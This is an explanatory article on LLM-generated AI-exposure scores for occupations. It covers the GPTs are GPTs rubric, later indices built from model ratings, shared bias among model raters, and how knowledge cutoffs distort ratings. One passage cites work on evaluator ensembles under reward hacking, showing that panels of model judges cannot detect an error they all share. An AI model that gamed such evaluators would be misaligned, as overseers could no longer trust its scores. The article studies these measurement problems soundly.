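# Circularity and self-assessment bias when language models rate what language models can do

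## How language models came to rate jobs for exposure to language models

An occupation's exposure to AI is an estimate of how much of its work an AI system could speed up. Labour economists compile these estimates because good records of how workers use AI are scarce and governments want to know which jobs may change before the change appears in employment statistics. They usually break each occupation into tasks, have a rater judge each task, and average the judgements. Earlier measures relied on experts, crowd workers or the text of patents. Since 2023, studies have often used a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT, to rate what LLMs can do.

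### Tasks and exposure

Most of this work starts from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes occupations and the tasks people do in them. Release 27.2 covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Each task is a line or two of text that belongs to one occupation. For example, online merchants e-mail customers to confirm a shipment, and acute care nurses set up and monitor ventilators. O*NET marks tasks as core or supplemental to the occupation. It also lists 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", which different occupations can share.

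Later studies copy or borrow from the procedure in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The paper defines a task as exposed if access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the output would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The authors admitted that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, and set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. The definition does not cover whether any firm adopts the tool or whether anyone loses a job.

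Each task gets one of three labels. Three ways of converting these labels into numbers give three measures, called α, β and ζ.

| Label | Meaning | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The LLM does not halve the time, or it lowers quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | The LLM alone halves the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | The LLM alone does not, but added software could | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

### From a line of text to a score

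One task that O*NET lists for allergists and immunologists is prescribing medication such as antihistamines and antibiotics. To rate it, the rater receives that text, the name of the occupation and a long prompt. The prompt describes an OpenAI model that works only with text, takes in at most 2,000 words of context, and has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. It also describes a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and the software or hardware that the task mentions. It then defines the labels, with lists of abilities that qualify (translating, summarising medium-length documents, writing code to do what someone used to do by hand), and gives a few worked examples.

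The allergist's task is one of those worked examples, so the authors labeled it themselves. They chose E2, reasoning that the model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes but a human must still make the final decision. That is sensible as a point about medicine, but it has little to do with added software or halving the time the task takes, which is what E2 is supposed to record.

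GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, used this prompt to label every pairing of task and occupation in the database. Much of the knowledge about AI in its labels therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt, who had already told it, for example, that language models can translate. GPT-4 still had to apply the listed abilities to particular jobs and guess how much time they would save.

An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones. For example, an occupation with two core tasks, labelled E2 and E0, and one supplemental task, labelled E1, has a β score of (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.4. Its α score is 0.2 and its ζ score is 0.6.

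β is the authors' default. By that measure Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half exposed. The version that the journal *Science* published in 2024, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, shows how much rides on the software. Counting LLMs with simple interfaces only, 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected. Adding current and likely future software brings the share to just over 46%. Most of that difference rests on products that the raters had to imagine.

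The authors and a group of contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI also labelled tasks, using a nearly identical rubric. They worked mainly on the broader activities, mostly without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to, while GPT-4 saw each task next to its occupation. The human and GPT-4 labels agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task counts as E1. But humans and GPT-4 each gave E1 to roughly 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning that many E1 labels at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation was only 0.22 for E1, compared with 0.65 for ζ, where the rater in effect decides only whether an LLM could help at all, with or without extra software.

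### Rater model and target system

An exposure rating can involve two AI systems. The *rater model* is the language model that gives the rating. The *target system* is the AI system whose effect on the task is being rated. They may be the same system, but the method doesn't require this.

"GPTs are GPTs", by Eloundou and colleagues, used an early version of GPT-4 as the rater but described the models being rated in three ways. In the introduction, the researchers referred to models like those available through ChatGPT at the time of labelling, which meant the GPT-3.5 family and not GPT-4. In a footnote, they wrote that the rubric names no particular model, though what they had seen of GPT-4 strongly motivated it. In the prompt, they told the rater to consider "the most powerful OpenAI large language model". Depending on the description, GPT-4 was rating its predecessor, itself, or language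 models in general, and for the E2 labels it was rating software that might not exist yet.

"GPTs are GPTs" acknowledges that GPT-4's labels shifted with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt, the choice of examples and the definitions of key terms. The prompt was adjusted to bring GPT-4's labels closer to a set of human ones, so the later agreement between the two is less independent than it looks. The paper warns against treating any one set of labels as ground truth and presents the human labels as its primary results.

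"GPTs are GPTs" also notes that its human annotators, who knew LLMs well, may have misjudged how useful an LLM is in occupations they did not know. It does not address whether GPT-4 had an accurate picture of what language models can do.

### Self-assessment as a method

GPT-4's labels were at first a supplement to human ones. Within about a year, other economists were openly and somewhat proudly building indices from model ratings alone.

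*Towards the Terminator Economy* (Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Università Cattolica in Milan, describes a method in which "LLMs assess their ability to perform" each of 19,281 O*NET tasks. Three small open models, Mistral, OpenChat and Orca Mini, rated every task from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Each task's score was the most common of its three ratings, or the lowest if all three differed. For example, completing accident reports, a task for taxi drivers, received ratings of 3, 2 and 3, so it scored 3. Colombo and colleagues then averaged the scores for each occupation, weighting tasks by their relevance, importance and frequency in O*NET.

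The models were rating how well an AI system could do the task, which is not strictly their own ability. Under the prompt, that system could be an LLM, an image-processing system or a robot, so a text-only chat model was also rating robots. The results can be odd. For vacuuming and washing the taxi, Mistral wrote that robots suit the task best because they can physically do the work, and then gave the task a 1.

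Colombo and colleagues conclude that about a third of US employment is highly exposed. Because they defined high exposure as the top third of the scores, a result near that figure was likely from the start. They defend the method by arguing that anyone can reproduce it and that researchers can repeat it with newer models to measure how much AI has improved. The second argument holds only if a model's ratings rise when the abilities of AI systems do.

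The Inter-American Development Bank published a more ambitious index in the same month. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado (2024) describe it in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* and call it GENOE, the AI Generated Index of Occupational Exposure. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name of an occupation and its full list of tasks, and asked how likely AI was to replace the occupation within one, five and ten years. They did this 100 times per occupation, each time in a fresh session, and averaged the answers. Across 759 occupations, the average score was 0.28 within one year, 0.38 within five and 0.44 within ten. At the one-year horizon, telephone operators scored 0.92 and athletes 0.05.

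These numbers measure the likelihood of replacement, not time saved, so they are not comparable with β. They also depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When Benítez-Rueda and Parrado had the model rate tasks one at a time and averaged the answers, the five-year figure rose from 0.38 to 0.56. The narrow confidence intervals from the hundred repetitions show only that GPT-4o answers consistently.

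Benítez-Rueda and Parrado tried one outside check, using an older index by the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans. That index rests on surveys of crowd workers, who said which human abilities AI applications relate to. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado replaced the survey answers with GPT-4o's and got almost the same index, with a correlation of 0.99. Both versions apply the same O*NET weights to the same 52 abilities, which raises the correlation. The crowd workers had also supplied opinions about AI, so the result is evidence that GPT-4o can reproduce common opinion, but it doesn't show whether that opinion was right.

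Benítez-Rueda and Parrado translated the one-year average into about 43 million US jobs at risk of displacement, while cautioning that this did not mean 43 million job losses. That year ended in August 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the payroll records of millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy. The one-year figure was far too high as a forecast of replacement, which is what GPT-4o was asked about, though it may have been closer as a judgement of what AI could technically do. The first limitation Benítez-Rueda and Parrado list is that the index depends on GPT-4o's knowledge and possible biases.

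The practice has continued with newer models. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 each score 17,951 pairs of occupation and task. The definition of exposure has also shifted. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of the UK Civil Service, takes its tasks from job adverts and defines exposure as the share of a task's content that current AI could perform, rather than the time it could save.

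### Where the scores go

Researchers mostly use the scores by attaching them to employment records and comparing how more and less exposed occupations have fared, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. The best-known result from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used this method, is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had followed the same path as in less exposed ones. In an earlier version of the study, they sorted occupations by GPT-4's β ratings and also used a measure drawn from conversations with the AI model Claude, according to a summary by Business Data Solutions, *Brynjolfsson, Chandar & Chen — Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). Because the ratings determine which occupations count as exposed in this kind of study, a misrated occupation is put in the wrong group before anyone looks at the payroll data.

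Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced the 2023 scores beyond the US labour market to a study of chatbot adoption in Denmark, an analysis of UK employment and wages, and research on job postings in 39 countries. They found that later work often omits the limits stated in the original paper. One such omission bears directly on self-assessment. Eloundou and colleagues treated the human labels as primary, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a paper on working conditions, uses the GPT-4 series as its main LLM measure and leaves out the human one.

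International organisations, consulting firms, financial institutions and governments use AI-generated scores to forecast disruption and plan job training, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The scores also reach workers, who read that an occupation is "highly exposed" and reasonably conclude that the job is in danger, as the economist Michelle Yin writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*.

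Yin is also among the method's main critics. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found that average exposure varies several-fold with the choice of rater model, and they object that the whole approach is circular. It assumes, as Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* puts it, that a chatbot can accurately assess its own capabilities. If it cannot, its ratings might be too high because it was trained on years of promotional writing about AI, or too low because its training text ends before the newest systems appeared. It is unclear which way a given rater errs, or how anyone could tell.

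## What is circular about the method, and when it causes error

Yin, Vu and Persico object to both the design and the instability of model-made exposure scores. In a passage that Northwestern University quotes, they write that "the technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach", and they regard the resulting biases as inherent to the design. They also argue that researchers cannot update old scores by giving a newer model the same rubric, because the two models differ in how generously they score. In their abstract, they warn against treating models that keep changing as "static instruments".

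Exposure ratings are not circular in the strict sense, because they don't assume their own conclusion. If GPT-4 labels a task E1, timing workers with and without a chatbot could show that the label is wrong. The ratings are closer to self-report, which is often good evidence. For example, people generally accept an adult's statement of their own age, even though it comes from the person concerned.

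### What has to go wrong

The method produces error when the rater model is wrong about what the target system can do and the mistake affects its rating. Suppose the rater's training text describes chatbots that cannot open a spreadsheet, but the target system handles spreadsheets well. The rater gives invoice reconciliation a low rating both times it is asked, and so does a model from a different company that learned from much the same text. A person who had read the same old articles and never tried the new system would probably rate the task low too.

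In this example, it makes little difference whether the rater and the target are the same system. The error comes from outdated information, so a different rater with the same information would make it too. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) criticize this reliance on the rater's existing information. They object to zero-shot ratings, which a model gives from the task text and instructions alone, because nothing outside the model supports them.

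Similarity between rater and target can still matter if both fail at the same things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions using another model's answers as the key. This tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right when both models had chosen it. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong when the grader had missed the question. An exposure rater doesn't mark answers, so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows that shared errors can bias an assessment in a predictable direction.

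A wrong view of AI would do less harm if researchers could detect it by comparing raters, but this gets harder as more raters make the same mistake.

### An error model for ratings

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, work this out for a British exposure index. They had nine models from three companies rate 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, in each of 25 occupational groups. That makes 1,100 combinations, which they call cells. They set the threshold at a 25% time saving instead of half, and each rating becomes a score between 0 and 1. They write the score that rater r gives to cell c as

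G_c(r) = G*_c + b_c + δ_c(r) + u_c(r)

- G*_c is the true exposure of the cell, which the researchers want to know.
- b_c is an error that every rater makes on that cell. This is the *shared bias*.
- δ_c(r) is a systematic deviation of one rater, which other models of the same company or version may have in common with it. A tendency to score harshly belongs here.
- u_c(r) is whatever is peculiar to this rater on this cell, including the luck of the draw when a model generates its answer partly at random.

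If a cell's true exposure is 0.40, the shared bias adds 0.20, the rater's own harshness subtracts 0.05, and chance adds 0.02, the rating is 0.57.

Running the same model repeatedly and averaging the results removes the random part of u, which is usually small. When Henseke and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro five times, the reliability of a single run's ranking was 0.96, where 1 means that runs order the cells identically. For GPT-4o it was 0.89. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado's hundred repetitions per occupation also reduced this random part. Averaging does not remove the model's δ or its stable quirks, because every repetition reproduces them.

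Averaging over several models shrinks those as well, because one model's low scores offset another's high ones. The models need to differ in age as well as in maker, because switching between versions of Google's Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching between companies. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

The shared bias does not shrink. The average over a panel of models is

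G*_c + b_c + (average δ) + (average u)

and as the panel grows more varied, the last two terms approach zero and the average settles on G*_c + b_c. A cell with a true exposure of 0.40 and a shared bias of +0.20 then produces the same ratings as a cell with a true exposure of 0.60 and no shared bias. No calculation on the ratings can separate the two cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version for panels of model judges: without an outside reference or further assumptions, neither the judges' scores nor their disagreement can identify an error common to all of them.

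A high reliability figure is therefore no reassurance about b. Henseke and colleagues report a reliability of 0.75 for one rater and 0.96 for the average of nine. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between cells rather than between raters. They estimate a variance of 0.0376 between cells and 0.0125 from the raters, so the share for one rater is 0.0376 / (0.0376 + 0.0125) = 0.75. Averaging over nine raters divides the rater variance by nine, which raises the share to 0.96.

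The 0.0376 contains both true exposure and shared bias. If half of it were shared bias unrelated to true exposure, the reliability would still be 0.96, but the correlation between the averaged ratings and true exposure would be only about 0.69. A bias that raised every cell equally would not affect these variances. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the 0.96 as reliability "with respect to δ and u alone".

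This algebra does not show that b differs from zero. The equation also assumes that each cell has one true exposure. In her IZA World of Labor article, Yin suggests that disagreement between models may reflect real uncertainty about whether exposure means partial automation of some tasks, higher productivity, or the disappearance of jobs. A rubric with a time threshold narrows the meaning but leaves room for interpretation, for instance about which extra software to imagine. Some of what the equation treats as rater error may therefore be different readings of the question. Yin would keep the measures, but asks researchers to report the range across methods.

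The equation also explains the warning about updating old scores. If one model rates a task in 2023 and another rates it in 2026, the change in the score is the change in true exposure plus the changes in all three errors. In the British panel, the average exposure score fell from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29 over three generations of Gemini. Across OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. AI systems improved throughout this period, so these changes are a poor guide to progress. They are evidence against Colombo and colleagues' hope of tracking that progress by repeating their ratings with newer models.

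### Shared errors where the answers are known

Nobody has measured b for exposure ratings, since that would require knowing the tasks' true exposure. Researchers have usually found many shared errors in other work where they could check the answers.

On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so replacing raters with more accurate ones may not make a panel more independent.

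Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average.

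Forecasting is closer to exposure rating, because the model has to judge something it cannot look up. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a similar result for models predicting the outcomes of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Two model judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real outcomes.

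Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

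The reason is that raters who are often wrong will often be wrong together, even by coincidence. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 30% of false claims, both would accept the same 9% of them if their errors were unrelated. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that share to 16.6%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 14.5%.

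These results do not measure b for exposure ratings, which are a different kind of judgement, but they make it hard to assume that b is zero. Agreement among models is weak evidence that an exposure rating is right.

### Four tasks and three raters

The effect of a shared bias depends on whether it changes the *level* of the ratings (how high they are overall) or their *ranking* (which tasks score higher than others).

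In the invented example below, three raters score two office tasks and two workshop tasks. The raters never differ by more than 0.02 on any task. In one case, every rating is about 0.10 too high. In the other, the workshop ratings are right on average and the office ratings are about 0.35 too high.

| Task | True exposure | Three raters, uniform shift | Three raters, office bias |
|---|---|---|---|
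| Write to a customer (office) | 0.60 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 |
| Chair a staff meeting (office) | 0.20 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.30 | 0.56, 0.55, 0.54 |
| Diagnose an engine fault (workshop) | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.54, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.46, 0.44 |
| Find the right spare part (workshop) | 0.35 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.36 |

With the uniform shift, all three raters put the tasks in the correct order, so a researcher who wanted to know only which tasks are more exposed would get the right answer. But a headline about the share of tasks scoring above 0.5 would be wrong, because the raters put it at two in four and the true share is one in four. A modest shift can have this effect if many tasks sit just below the cutoff.

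The office bias produces the same headline figure, two in four, but also makes the ranking wrong. Chairing a meeting is actually the least exposed of the four tasks, but all three raters place it second. The raters agree just as closely as before, so the researcher can't tell from their answers which of the two cases applies.

The difference matters when economists use the scores in a regression. Suppose each task is a whole job and AI has no effect on employment. Employment in office jobs falls by 4% for some other reason, while employment in workshop jobs doesn't change. A regression of employment change on true exposure gives a slope of zero, because office and workshop jobs have the same average exposure, 0.40. Adding 0.10 to every score leaves the slope at zero.

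With the office bias, the slope is −6.7 percentage points per unit of exposure. AI appears to have reduced employment in the job scored 0.95 by about 4 points more than in the job scored 0.35, although it had no effect on either. Repeating the regression with each rater's scores gives slopes between −6.5 and −6.9, so the false result looks robust. Henseke and colleagues run every estimate once per model in this way, and they acknowledge that this cannot reveal a bias the models share.

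Purely random error in the scores would usually be less misleading than the office bias. Random error tends to pull an estimated slope towards zero, so researchers understate an effect more often than they find one that doesn't exist. The office bias varies with the type of work, so it can create a false effect, or enlarge or hide a real one. Economists call an error non-classical when it depends on the thing measured or on something related to it, and Yin and colleagues use that term for the error in exposure scores.

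An office bias is hard to spot in real data. Across British occupations, Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between exposure and the share of people working mainly from home. After 2022, new job adverts fell more in exposed occupations, but this difference disappeared from the pooled estimate once the researchers allowed for separate trends in jobs that can be done from home. Much of the overlap between exposure and remote work may be genuine, since language models and office workers both deal mainly in text, but ratings with an office bias would overlap with remote work too.

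*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) gives one example of how shared error divides between the two types. Zerhoudi had six models answer survey questions as if they were people in 12 countries, then compared the results with real surveys. The six models shared 58% of the error variance. About two-thirds of this shared error was the same in every country for a given question, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared countries, much as a uniform shift cancels in a ranking. The rest varied by country and remained in the comparisons.

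Zerhoudi could also correct part of the error, because the true answers were available. He measured the shared bias in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which cut the average error there from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement among the models did not change, as the error model implies. The two-thirds figure may not hold for exposure ratings, but it suggests that comparisons between jobs may be more reliable than headline shares, though they could still be wrong.

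### Circularity in validation

Researchers can look for a shared bias by comparing the ratings with data that doesn't come from the models. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a review for economists, examines how a validation sample, a set of cases with trustworthy measurements, can support valid conclusions however biased the AI predictions are. Such measurements are hard to find for exposure. Researchers often ask workers whether they use AI instead, reasoning that people in highly exposed jobs should use it more.

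Henseke and colleagues point out a second circle here. Workers and models may have learned the same public story about which jobs AI affects. The researchers write a worker's reported use as A = A* + e₂, where A* is actual use and e₂ is the mistake in the report. Trouble arises if

cov(b, e₂) > 0

which means that workers tend to over-report AI use in the same kinds of work where models overrate exposure. For example, people often discuss AI as a problem-solving tool. That talk could raise a model's rating of problem-solving tasks, and also lead workers to call their problem-solving software AI. Meanwhile, workers might not think to mention a grammar checker that does use AI.

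Suppose that 20% of analysts and 20% of mechanics actually use AI. Talk about AI in offices leads half of the other analysts to count ordinary software as AI, so 60% of analysts report using it, compared with 20% of mechanics. A model trained on the same talk gives analysts a score of 0.6 and mechanics 0.3. The survey seems to confirm the ratings, although actual use is the same in both groups. Averaging the ratings of more models would strengthen this false confirmation, because it would remove noise and bring the ratings closer to the mistaken reports.

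This requires both a shared bias and a matching mistake by workers, and nobody has shown that either exists. Other reporting mistakes could lower the correlation, for instance if workers don't notice the AI inside their software. Henseke and colleagues therefore say that the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

They test indirectly whether a common story is all that links ratings to reported use. If it were, their index should add little to older exposure measures, which draw on the same literature, and should do worse at predicting answers to a question that doesn't mention AI. In their survey, moving up the exposure ranking by an interquartile range, about half of the workforce, goes with a 22.6-point rise in the probability of reporting AI software. After they account for nine other exposure measures, the rise is 15.4 points. For a question about software that simplifies complex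 mental tasks, which doesn't mention AI, the rise is 17.8 points.

These figures make it less likely that shared beliefs alone explain the association, but shared beliefs may still inflate it. The outcome in the first test is still what workers say about AI, and the two survey questions differ in the software they cover as well as in their wording. Pay and job adverts do not depend on what workers call AI, but in those tests the researchers could not separate exposure from other trends, including remote work.

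Records of what people ask an AI assistant avoid the problem of survey wording, but they are not fully independent of the ratings, because a newer model may have learned from reports of how people use AI. Henseke and colleagues tested for this by checking whether newer models gave higher ratings than older models from the same company to tasks people often use AI for. Of the six pairs of models they compared, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a statistically significant shift towards tasks common in conversations with the assistant Claude. They could not tell whether the newer model had learned from reports of AI use or was better at judging the tasks.

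## What training text and knowledge cutoffs do to a model's view of AI

Unless a researcher supplies current evidence in the prompt, a rater model has to rely on what it learned in training, much of it from what people have written about AI. Promotional and speculative writing should raise the model's exposure ratings. Its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, should lower them. Newer models' training text also describes how people use AI, so these models may rate a task highly because it is popular with chatbot users, even if a chatbot saves little time on it.

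### Promotional and speculative writing

The evidence that models absorb attitudes to AI is indirect, because it comes from questions about AI in general rather than from exposure ratings. In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) gave seven models and three groups of people the same 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across many fields. They asked, for example, how excited respondents were about AGI, whether they trusted it, and what it would do for healthcare and jobs. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models' scores ranged from 3.32 for Google's Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4, and the people averaged 2.97.

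The human sample was small (337 people) and unusual, since most were in Serbia and many were young. But one of the three groups came from an international community of futurists, who might be expected to like the idea of AGI, and even they averaged only 3.09. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Bojić and colleagues tested them around New Year 2024, and the assistants in common use were several generations newer by the time Dolan (2026) reported the study to a wider public in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI*.

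Bojić and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain more positive than negative writing about technology, and that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's answers, may encourage positive ones. They worry that companies could use fine-tuning to promote their own products. In a later account, *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, Bojić recalls a student remarking that commercial models seemed more positive about AGI than open ones, but adds that the study did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation. The scores don't really support the student's remark, since three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and Mixtral) averaged 3.86, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard averaged 3.74. Commercial interest is therefore not an obvious explanation, though the study cannot separate the effects of training text and fine-tuning.

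Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

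Only a small part of this contrast comes from the method. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which reduces chance variation, while each researcher answered once. Judging by his figures for the models' run-to-run consistency, single answers would have varied about a quarter more than the averages did. The researchers' answers varied five times as much as those averages.

It seems unlikely that so many models arrived at nearly the same figure independently when experts disagree this much. Kauk thinks they probably echo their training text, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. This explanation fits less well with the finding that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk leaves open whether some models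 draw partly on an understanding of their own abilities.

Neither study asked models what AI can do at work, so neither shows that exposure ratings are too high. But both make it more plausible that a model asked about AI will repeat a common view of it. Whether that view is hopeful or fearful may matter little for exposure ratings. A company advertising an AI product and a critic warning that AI will take over both describe very capable AI, so a model that learned from either could overrate what a chatbot does for an accountant. Reports of chatbots inventing legal citations or misleading customers would push its ratings down.

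Hype is also unlikely to raise every rating by the same amount, because people write far more about AI in programming and marketing than about AI in plumbing or machine repair. If this writing is too optimistic, it would distort the ranking of jobs as well as their overall ratings, much like the office bias described earlier.

Newer raters may have learned from the exposure studies. Henseke and colleagues point out that the training text probably includes the academic and policy writing that defined AI exposure. A model that rates telemarketing in 2026 may partly be reproducing a published ranking that put telemarketers near the top.

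Researchers who test models as forecasters face a similar problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on the prediction site Manifold Markets about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model trained on those pages could match the human forecasters by copying them. Similarly, a new rater could agree with the 2023 human exposure labels because it was trained on them, or on articles about them.

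### How old the information is

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training text ends in September 2021, with a small amount of more recent material. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later, in November 2022. When Eloundou and colleagues published GPT-4's exposure labels in March 2023, most of the model's training text was at least eighteen months old. That text included little or nothing about people using ChatGPT at work, and most of its material on language models concerned GPT-3 and older systems.

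The prompt made up for part of this gap because it listed abilities and the authors had tuned it towards human labels. The cutoff could still affect what the prompt left open, such as how good a draft would be and how much time it would save.

The knowledge cutoff could matter most for E2, the label for tasks that need extra software built on a language model. Few such products existed at the September 2021 cutoff, so GPT-4 had few examples for judging what such products might do. This should have made it too cautious about applying the E2 label, unless speculative writing about future products made up for the lack of examples. To measure the effect, a researcher would need two versions of GPT-4 that differed only in their cutoff.

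GPT-4 had a long lag between its training cutoff and its release, but every model has some lag. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists models' release dates alongside their developers' stated cutoffs. The gap was about four months for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, ten months for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and thirteen months for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Researchers often keep using a model long after its release, and others use its scores for even longer.

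In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

If a rater's training text ends in October 2025, it may include the finding that agents fail at nearly all freelance projects (the 2.5% figure), but it won't include the later 41.3% figure. A researcher who asks that model about AI in November 2026 will get ratings that don't take the later figure into account.

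Exposure ratings should not have risen sixteenfold over the same period. The index counts projects that an agent completes to a professional standard by itself, while exposure only requires that AI save a worker enough time. An agent that failed a design project in 2025 may still have produced drafts that saved the designer half a day. A rater with old information could therefore have correctly rated some tasks as exposed even though agents could not yet complete them. It is more likely to misrate tasks that need many steps or several programs, where an older system would have saved little time. A cutoff can therefore also distort the ranking, by keeping ratings too low for the tasks on which AI has improved most.

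Exaggerated claims about AI can also become more accurate as systems improve. A company that claimed in early 2025 that its agents could handle freelance projects from start to finish was exaggerating, but by late 2026 the claim was much closer to the truth. A rater that had learned from such claims might rate newer systems reasonably by accident, because the exaggeration would partly offset the age of the text. There is no reason to expect the two errors to offset each other equally across tasks.

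### Models' errors about their own cutoffs

A cutoff would be less of a problem if a model could identify when its information ended and allow for later progress. Pęzik and colleagues tested when models' information ends by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers against the correct ones. They then used an algorithm to find dates after which a model's scores dropped sharply. Some models had two such drops, which may reflect separate phases of training. The researchers compared these dates with the cutoff each developer states and the one the model itself gives.

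| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Sharp drops in news knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
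| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |

Developers had stated a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Six of those models gave the same month as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier one. At least nine were a year or more too early. The answer from gpt-oss-120b was nearly three years too early and matches the cutoff of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model may have picked it up from the many ChatGPT answers posted online, which would fit with models' wider confusion about which version they are.

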